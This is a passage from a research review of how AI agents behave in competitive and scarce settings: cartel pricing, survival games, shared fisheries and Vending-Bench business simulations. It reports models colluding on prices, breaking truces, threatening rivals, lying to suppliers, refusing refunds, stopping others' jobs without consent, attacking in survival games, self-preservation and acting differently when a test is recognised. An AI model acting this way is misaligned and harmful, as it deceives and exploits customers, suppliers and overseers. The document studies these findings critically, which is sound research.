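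1. They copy a running market, including both agents' histories and the random numbers that will influence their next choices.
2. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period.
3. They let both markets continue and compare the other firm's prices in the two.
4. They calculate whether the firm that cut earned more over the next several periods than it did in the market without the cut.

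For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one of them cuts to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, so its response is 1.

A firm that only maximizes its current profit will follow a rival's price cut part of the way, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut in this market, so a response above zero is not enough to show punishment. For trained pairs of agents, Tran and Yu therefore count a high price as enforced only if the rival's response is larger than this and the cut loses money. When they tested the method on language models they had told to punish, it detected the punishment.

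### What training on profit taught

The main experiments train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with reinforcement learning, using its own profit as the reward and a discount factor of 0.9. The model reads the results of the last eight periods and outputs its next price. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs eight sessions in parallel and makes a price more likely if it led to more profit than the group's average. Before training, the model charged about 7.4 on average and earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit.

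In self-play, the model learned to charge a fixed markup of 0.50 over its cost, whatever its rival charged. The resulting price was close to the competitive one. The rival was a copy of the model and never undercut it in any regular way, so training gave the model no incentive to link its price to the rival's.

A second set of agents trained against a tit-for-tat program, which charged whatever price the agent had charged in the previous period. Each price cut won customers for one period before the program matched it in the next, so these agents learned to stay at the monopoly price. Agents trained with a discount factor of zero, which gives future profits no weight, undercut the same program until they reached the competitive price.

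The third rival was a cheater that normally charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut its price by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time. Agents learned to copy its price from the previous period. This was profitable because, after a price cut, the cheater often returned to the monopoly price, so the agent was the cheaper seller.

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind, with profit as a multiple of the competitive profit.

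| Rival during training | What the agent learned | Price | Profit | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A fixed markup | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 |
| One that copies prices | To avoid cutting | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 |
| One that cheats | To match cuts | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1 |

The pairs in the last two rows earned almost the same cartel profits, but their agents responded differently to price cuts. A 10 per cent cut against an agent trained on the copying rival gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit, because that agent had learned to avoid cuts that would be punished but not to punish them itself. The same cut lost 0.18 against an agent trained on the cheater, which responded by cutting its own price.

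Whether cheating was profitable varied between training runs. Seven of the nine pairs held high prices. In four of those, the price cut lost the firm money, though only slightly in two. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the lower price, switching every period, so the firm that cut first came out ahead. In the remaining two pairs, prices collapsed to cost or below.

Even the four successful pairs deterred only large price cuts. Their price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a small cut can raise both firms' profits if both adopt it. Cuts of 20 per cent lost money, while a 10 per cent cut roughly breaks even. The firm that makes it gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit at first, then loses 0.434 in the next period when its rival matches the cut.

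These results are good evidence that agents trained on profit can form and enforce a cartel without being told to collude. They provide little information about how often this would happen. With nine runs, the 95 per cent interval for the share of enforcing pairs is 14 to 79 per cent, and the experiments cover only small models and markets with two firms.

### The price war that no run found

The agents could have earned more against the cheater by fighting it. If an agent responded to cheating with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the competitive price, the cheater stopped for ten periods. Each such price war cost 27 per cent of a period's competitive profit, but always fighting the cheater earned 5 per cent more over a session than always matching its price.

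None of the language models learned this unaided. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cheat. It could match a cheat by repeating a number from its prompt, but the price for a war did not appear there. Tran and Yu calculate that a war early in a session would have earned about one period's competitive profit more than matching. That gain was large enough to learn from, but the agents hardly ever tried a war.

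Larger models might not solve this problem. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters started a war in at most 1.5 per cent of their answers. Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, learned to fight in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience as the language models. With roughly the same amount of experience, they learned to fight in only one of 50 runs.

The researchers also replaced one in ten of the agent's responses to cheating with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs with the main model, the agent then learned to respond with price wars in 30 to 58 per cent of the cases where it chose for itself. It did not learn this when the researchers left the forced wars out of the training update, so experiencing the benefits of those wars was not enough.

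Most agents repeated the price war only in situations similar to those where the researchers had forced it. Two agents fought when a rival cut its price from the monopoly level, but usually just matched a cut from 2.00, the price at which their copies had settled. Another agent, trained in sessions of 16 periods, fought in period 3 but not in period 51. Only one of the four pairs enforced its high price against a 10 per cent cut. Learning to punish one rival therefore did not reliably teach an agent to punish rivals in general.

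### Prompts and market information

Language models can also punish price cuts without training on the task. Tran and Yu ran GPT-5.2 with a prompt from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had reported high prices among language-model agents. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's 10 per cent price cut, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. When instructed to consider only the current period's profit, its response to the cut fell to about that of a firm without a punishment strategy.

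The agents' written responses were a poor predictor of their behaviour. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's responses and in up to 16 per cent of some other models' responses, but none of those other models retaliated in the tests.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) shows that the information an agent receives strongly affects the prices it sets. The study used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full price history, including the rival's prices, kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved close to cost.

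In further tests in a market with differentiated products, changing the form of the answer made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history lowered prices the most. This is consistent with the idea that collusion needs a threat of punishment, since a firm that cannot see a price cut has trouble punishing it. But the price measurements alone do not show that a threat kept prices high, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion", partly because of its legal meaning.

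In the market with identical products, most conventional learning programs ended up pricing near cost. One method often kept prices high, but among the others, 20 of 21 pairings were near cost after ten million periods. PPO, which learns from long-run reward, ended near cost in five of its seven pairings, so rewarding a program for total profit over time is not enough to produce high prices.

Language models can still appeal to sellers who aren't colluding. Over 2,000 periods, the agents with summarized histories earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit against each of four conventional programs, mainly by finding prices just low enough to undercut them. Given more time, the conventional programs might have caught up.

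### Selling below cost

Agents may also compete so hard that they ruin themselves. In the market where Karten and colleagues observed bankruptcies, firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 undercut one another until they were selling below their unit cost of 1. They would have earned more by colluding, but they did not manage to keep prices up while their rivals were still in business.

The researchers first tried a "Stabilizing Firm" prompt, which instructed a firm never to sell below cost, including overhead, and not to follow competitors' price cuts. The prompt also included the firm's most successful past days. When each buyer saw only one seller, giving three of the five firms this prompt cut bankruptcies to between 13 and 20 per cent, depending on the model. When buyers compared three sellers, more than 80 per cent of the Gemini firms still failed with three stabilizing firms, while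 7 per cent failed when all five were stabilizing firms.

A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, was then trained against fixed copies of its untrained self. At first all five firms received the stabilizing prompt, and fewer received it as more firms survived. Over 27 rounds, the overall survival rate rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the average price settled near 2. The market's stability score, which combines bankruptcies and price swings, rose from 0.39 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary competitors also survived more often, which suggests that the trained firms changed the market and did not merely protect themselves.

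The remedy may also make buyers pay more than necessary. If the simulation's 30 or so daily buyers each take one unit and divide evenly among five firms, overhead raises the unit cost from 1 to about 1.33. A price of 2 is well above that, although the firms also pay a tax on their cash. Karten and colleagues' overall score for a model counts the survival of firms as "welfare" and also rewards profit, but doesn't penalize a high, steady price. A cartel could therefore score well on the parts that concern this market.

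A trained firm that holds its price while others cut has learned a restraint that benefits its competitors, partly at buyers' expense, though it is not enforcing a cartel because it does not punish the firms that cut. A test of the remedy should therefore measure what buyers pay as well as how many firms survive. It should also include rivals that keep learning, because they might find ways to exploit a firm that never follows a price cut.

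### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (first released in 2020, published in a journal in 2024). It studies German petrol stations, which have to report their price changes to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred its use from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to its rivals.

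Stations might adopt the software because of local conditions that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether a station adopted from adoption by other stations of the same brand, which would reflect a decision at headquarters.

In the 2020 version, adoption raised margins (the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost) by about 9 per cent on average. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

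Better demand prediction does not easily explain this pattern, since it should also have helped stations without a competitor. The delay is consistent with programs that gradually learned to avoid competing. But the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and they could not inspect the programs or force a price cut in a copy of the market to see how the programs would respond. The software may have followed simple rules for reacting to rivals, and Chica and colleagues point to theoretical work in which such rules raise prices without coordination. The study is therefore stronger evidence that pricing software can weaken competition than that the software learned to punish undercutting.

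## Language-model agents in games of scarcity

A Gathering agent starts with random actions and learns to fire its beam only if firing leads to more apples. A language model starts a game with habits it acquired by learning to predict huge amounts of human text and from further training by its developer. Its prompt contains the rules and often a record of earlier moves, so it can react to what has happened, but the game's rewards usually do not change its weights.

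An attack in Gathering is therefore evidence about what the game rewards, whereas an attack by a language-model agent is evidence of a disposition that the model already had and the prompt brought out. Such an agent may attack when it has nothing to gain, or hold back when an attack would benefit it. The pricing agents that Tran and Yu trained on profit reflect both influences, since they started with a language model's habits and then learned from the market.

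Language models can learn self-preserving behavior from text alone, without a game or a reward for surviving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers that present the model's continued operation as worth preserving. One answer to "Are you alive?" says that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns. Self-preserving behavior was strongest in models whose training answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing, and weaker when the answers gave only practical reasons.

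### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid that resembles Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stands still, and it dies when its energy runs out. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source. Agents can send messages, share energy, and use 150 units to produce offspring. They can also kill an agent they see and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

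In runs of 1,000 steps where energy sources kept returning, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced a lot and shared little. The researchers then created extreme scarcity by placing two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. The table shows the percentage of trials with an attack or with sharing. For the last column, the prompt also contained the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

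| Model | Attack | Sharing | Attack with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80 per cent, although the summary of Masumori and Ikegami's paper reports such rates "in the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, yet Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

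The paper does not give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported standard deviations match six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o's 83.3 per cent would then be five attacks in six trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to almost 100 per cent. If the "game" sentence had no effect on GPT-4o, a gap as large as five attacks versus one would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

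Attacking could extend an agent's life only briefly. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other agent adds at most 20 more. One agent nevertheless reasoned that attacking might be the only way to survive, and sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

To check whether the word "kill" explained the results, the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", which made little difference in preliminary tests. But all three versions suggested attacking. The sample prompt in the paper also has a line for naming a target and asks the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which invites the model to play a character.

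A further experiment casts doubt on a general survival instinct. The researchers told single agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half its trials, followed the instruction every time. GPT-4.1-mini had never attacked, but it followed the instruction in only a third of its trials, though it always did when the path was safe. If a single survival drive caused both the attacks and the avoidance of poison, the same models should have shown both.

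Other studies disagree about how much the wording of prompts matters. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models split into egoists and altruists under every prompt tested. *The Energy Society* (2026) links each agent's survival to the amount of text it generates. When its agents competed, some gave one another self-serving recommendations, which suggests that studies looking only for attacks can miss milder ways of gaining at a rival's expense.

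### Models that write the policy

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* studies a case between agents that bring a disposition to a game and agents that learn one by playing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a Python program for playing Gathering or Cleanup, and ten agents ran that program. The model then received the program and the average reward per agent, and wrote an improved version. It did this three times. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the agents' policy changed in response to reward.

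In a second condition, the model also received the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, with a definition of each. In both conditions, it was told to maximize the average reward per agent. The table gives the group's total reward per step, averaged over three runs.

| Game and model | First program | Revised with reward only | Revised with reward and group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
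| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The paper includes two of the Gathering programs. The program written with group measures assigned each square to the agent that could reach it first, and never fired the beam. The program written with reward alone gave each agent a vertical strip of the map, but also made it finish off rivals already hit, chase wounded ones within eight squares, and shoot at any that came very close.

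These combat rules served no purpose, because every agent ran the same program and the goal was to maximize their average reward. Removing another agent only took a harvester away from the group. The idea may have come from descriptions of such games in the model's training data, or from the prompt, which described a beam that removes "rivals" and supplied a ready-made function called "exploitative_action".

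The fighting seems to have reduced the harvest only slightly. About 120 apples return every 25 steps, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 per step, and Gemini's programs collected roughly 95 per cent of that with either kind of feedback. Claude's two averages differ by only 2 per cent.

Group measures helped much more in Cleanup, where Gemini's yield rose by 54 per cent. A low reward there can mean that too few or too many agents are cleaning the river. The group measures help distinguish these cases, since low sustainability points to too few cleaners and low equality points to too many. With these measures, the model wrote a program that assigned more cleaners as the river got dirtier. A program written from reward alone let only four of the ten agents clean.

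Because all ten agents shared a program, we can learn little from this experiment about rivals with different interests. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies under either selfish or group-minded instructions, then mixed the strategies in the same games. In one game, n players share a stock, and each takes either a modest share or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, the stock fully regrows.

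The incentive to take more grows with the size of the group. Suppose a modest player takes 2 units and a greedy one takes 4. Under the game's regrowth formula, one greedy player lowers the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four, but by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64, so the damage barely affects the greedy player in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In larger groups, selfish instructions took over and everyone got poor results. Competition among users spread selfish behavior that the models could already produce on request, even though the simulation included no reward training.

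### Managing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of language models in a commons, using the models of that time. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

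The agents could take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each of them 120 tons over a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. Many of the 15 models still emptied it in the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of its runs. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, largely confirmed the original results on model size.

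Overfishing by these agents is poor evidence of greed, because even a selfish agent that planned ahead would have wanted to preserve the fish stock. Piatti and colleagues attribute the overfishing to the agents' failure to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. Asking the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

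The researchers also tested deliberate selfishness by adding a newcomer, told to maximize its own profit, to four GPT-4o agents that had already fished together for three months. The share of runs that lasted the year fell to 33.3 per cent. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a related study in which models built for step-by-step reasoning more often lived off others' contributions and avoided paying to punish those who did so. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), agents seeking electricity for themselves overdrew a shared reserve to their own disadvantage.

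*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* reports that reasoning did help in a recent version of the fishery. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and the agents can write laws as computer code and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. With lawmaking, only one of 40 runs reached the end without anyone starving. Extended reasoning raised this to 11 of 40, in every case by removing members.

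Giving the group 100 units of savings at the start also raised the count to 11 groups, but ten of those kept all five members. The agents rarely proposed exile once they had savings to share. This resembles Gathering, where abundance removed the reason to attack, except that the language models responded to abundance without any training in the game.

The agents' willingness to exclude someone also depended heavily on how the choice was presented, so their votes reflect the ballot as well as the model. Agents voted for a removal law 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the victim, but 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. In a separate test under the harshest conditions, 34 per cent of votes favored the agent's own removal. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and one about self-interest cut it to 2.5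 per cent.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

The dilemma becomes more practical when each agent works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that each serve one user with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The agents in a team could message one another. The table shows the results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

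| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honored that request about twice as often as the team did.

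Agents came closest to aggression in the computing setting, where 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their budget could cover. Any agent could stop or shrink another user's job. GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. All the agents had the same tools and rules, so the difference points to dispositions the models already had. However, Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, even in its own episodes, and its judgments were not checked against those of people.

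Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total value than episodes of the same scenario without it. Perolat and colleagues' orchard also did better when agents tagged each other. In both cases, some individuals lost out.

Passivity did more to hold the teams back, so separate agents can waste a shared resource without competing very hard for it. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Adding a lead agent to set priorities improved results at every team size. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team to 95 per cent, above the coordinator. For food orders and trips, agents often checked out before reading the message that contained the request. Blocking checkout until they had read their messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent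 for simply rerunning them.

### Stories about survival

Human writing is full of stories about people fighting over the last food and machines refusing to be switched off, and a model that attacks in a barren world may be continuing such a story. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behavior to survival reasoning in human text. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), which examined what models wrote rather than what they did, found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models. It interprets this as recombined human talk about survival.

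Anthropic came to a similar view about its Claude models' actions after they resorted to blackmail in tests. It believes the behavior came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, The Next Web (2026) reported. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said that training on examples of good behavior had not been enough, and that teaching the model why the bad behavior was wrong worked better.

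An attack copied from a story is as harmful as any other, but if copying were the whole explanation, attacks should be rare in situations that don't resemble stories. Two starving agents in an empty world resemble a story, but GPT and Qwen agents also stopped other users' jobs in a less story-like setting, where the computing budget was shared. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic likewise reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests alongside new kinds of harmful behavior in other simulated workplaces.

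### Recognizing a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In the trials with two starving agents, two of the three models that had attacked did so less when the prompt included the "game" sentence, and no model attacked more. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that in tests like the blackmail ones, models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real. Both findings suggest that tests could understate how aggressive models are.

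The evidence is thin, however. The added sentence may have changed how GPT-4o thought a player should behave, rather than whether it believed the world was real. A prompt full of grid coordinates and numbered agents already looks like a simulation, so GPT-4o may well have believed it was in one when it attacked. If so, the attacks could overstate how readily it would attack anyone it believed was real. To find out, researchers would have to keep the payoffs fixed, vary how realistic the setting looks, and check in each run whether the model believed it was real.

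## Language-model agents told to make money

A language-model agent that runs a business can gain at the expense of its rivals, suppliers or customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one year and tries to make as much money as it can. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models compete at the same location. Some models formed price cartels and others refused to join them, although all had the same goal. A few also tried to control a rival's prices by becoming its wholesaler, which is the closest these agents came to restricting others' access to a supply.

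### Running the machine

An agent starts with $500 and runs the business as follows:

1. It searches the web for wholesalers, then negotiates and orders by email.
2. It moves delivered goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices.
3. Customers buy more or less depending on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.
4. The agent pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, its run ends.

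Some wholesalers try to cheat the agent. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, tells each agent that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end of the year. This goal is only an instruction in the prompt, and the test doesn't train the agents with revenue as a reward. If two models behave differently under these rules, the difference must come from their earlier training, the rivals they faced, or chance.

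In the arena, agents can email and trade with one another, and Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales.

The rules give agents little reason to drive a rival out or to stockpile goods. A rival needs only $2 a day to stay in the game, so a price war is unlikely to remove it. Any agent can also look for another wholesaler, so buying up one wholesaler's stock would not leave a rival without goods for long.

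### Cartels under one set of rules

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 played six arena games against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and it proposed or joined a price cartel in every one. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that it first objected that price fixing was illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later took part. It also proposed dividing the product lines between the machines and reasoned that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement, according to *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026). The effect on buyers would be much the same as price fixing, because no two machines would compete on the price of the same product.

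Most of these cartels ended when Opus 5 undercut its partners. Undercutting is more tempting here than in Calvano and colleagues' market because nearly all customers buy from the cheapest machine. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two, and Kimi K3 one. In one game, Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that their deal would last all year, broke it 12 days later, and waited another week before admitting it. In another, Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning to keep cutting prices on its most profitable products.

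Other Claude models behaved differently under the same rules. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted some invitations and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 5 per cent of the time. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal, but even allowing for that, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

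The sharpest contrast is between Opus 5, which colluded in all six of its games, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, which colluded in none of its four. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a split this clean would occur by chance only about once in 210 times. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times in its arena games against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 in September 2026, and rejected the idea every time. Opus 5 had faced different rivals, and neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded, so Opus 5.5 may have received fewer offers to collude. That can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 5.5 kept raising the possibility in its own reasoning and deciding against it.

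Opus 4.8 openly made the threats of punishment that define collusion in the strict sense. In one game it agreed to a deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It often warned other agents that it would start a price war if they did not keep to the agreed prices. In one message it threatened predation to protect the cartel, telling a rival that it and a third agent had far larger reserves and that the rival would run out of money first. Researchers would have to force a price cut, as Tran and Yu did in their market, to find out whether the threats kept prices up.

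### Becoming a rival's wholesaler

Arena agents can trade, so one that finds a cheap supplier can sell stock to the others and then use their dependence on it. Andon Labs lists using supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices among the practices it saw in three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Fable 5 similarly planned to profit from a rival while "locking him into a dependent relationship" in which Fable 5 controlled the supply chain. Opus 5 offered its rivals bulk discounts if they kept to set retail prices. Miranda writes that GPT-5.6 Sol refused and repeatedly reported it to the simulated management.

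This can give the wholesaler enough power to raise a rival's retail price. Suppose a rival buys cans for $1.40 from its own supplier and sells 60 a week at $2, for a profit of $36. An agent that pays $1 per can offers to supply the rival at $1.20 if the rival charges customers at least $2.50. The rival would then sell 30 cans but make $1.30 on each, or $39 in total, so it accepts. The agent earns 20 cents on every can it supplies, and can also win over the 30 customers that the higher price drives away.

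If the rival's own supplier had charged $1.30, the rival would have earned $42 without the deal and turned it down. The wholesaler's power depends on how much worse the rival's next-best supplier is. That power is greatest when that supplier has just gone out of business, which can happen in this simulation, and it disappears once the rival finds another good supplier.

The agents in these cases sold goods to a rival and used the supply to control its prices. This was neither hoarding, since they passed the goods on, nor exclusion, which would have meant refusing to sell to a rival with no other supplier. A Gathering agent gains when its rival is out of play, but an agent that supplies its rival has a reason to keep it in business, as long as the rival keeps buying and charges higher prices. The tactic is therefore closer to a cartel than to an attack. The evidence consists of individual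 cases, so it shows that several models use the tactic but not how often it works.

### Who bears the cost

In the recent rounds, models deceive suppliers more often than anyone else. Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

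Opus 5.5 met this standard several times. In one run it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested from its current supplier and failed to get. The new supplier matched the $1.00. In another run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45, then told another that the first already charged $2.45, when the first actually charged $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that no one had charged it for.

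Opus 5 once told a supplier that it had physically opened a box and found the wrong items, and got 72 replacement units free. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 had told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought from no one else. Claude World, a website about the Claude models, reports that the model had in fact been ordering from competitors and that the claim got it a 40 per cent discount. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

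The table groups the main acts by who they harmed. Cartels are listed under customers, who pay the higher prices, and broken truces under the rival that kept the truce.

| Model | Rivals | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, as a group | Supply used to dictate prices | False quotes | Cartels, false claims about refunds |
| Opus 4.8 | Threats of a price war | None found | Cartels |
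| Fable 5 | Plan to make a rival dependent | False quotes | Cartels |
| Opus 5 | Broken truces, discounts with conditions | False quotes, a false complaint | Cartels, refused refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | None reported | False quotes and price histories | Refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | None reported | False quotes, goods kept without payment | Sale of stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | Lies | False quotes, hidden duplicate shipments | Refused most refunds |

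Opus 5.5 gave up cartels but kept deceiving suppliers, so a model's honesty in one kind of dealing is a poor guide to its honesty in others. Fable 5 was also inconsistent, calling price fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" but later in the same run considering a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". However, it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm.

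### Whether misconduct paid

Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 is its average from the version of the test in which a model runs its vending machine alone and has nobody to collude with. Cartels therefore could not have contributed to that figure, though lies to suppliers and refused refunds could have. Several press reports nevertheless connect the balance with Opus 5's cartels. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for example, describes it as the result of competition with rival agents.

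The table gives average balances from the solo version, with five or six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

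The two honest models here had the highest and lowest balances, so lying was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high balance. Andon Labs says the best models get good prices by negotiating persistently with suppliers or finding better ones. GPT-6 Astra did this without lying.

Arena results point the same way. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its games and finished behind both of its rivals. GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, averaging $10,530 against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. It won without a cartel, though it was dishonest with its suppliers.

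Among the Opus models, however, misconduct and earnings fell and rose together. Opus 4.8 behaved better than the earlier 2026 versions but earned much less than Opus 4.7. Both misconduct and earnings rose again with Opus 5. Novak reports that, before Opus 4.8, Anthropic had removed some training that, in the company's words, "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Andon Labs believes that this training had contributed to the dishonesty.

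The same training could have produced the skill and the dishonesty without one causing the other. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. It also accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. An honest trader could have avoided all these mistakes. Opus 4.8 did considerably better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort, perhaps because it then filled its memory more slowly and forgot less.

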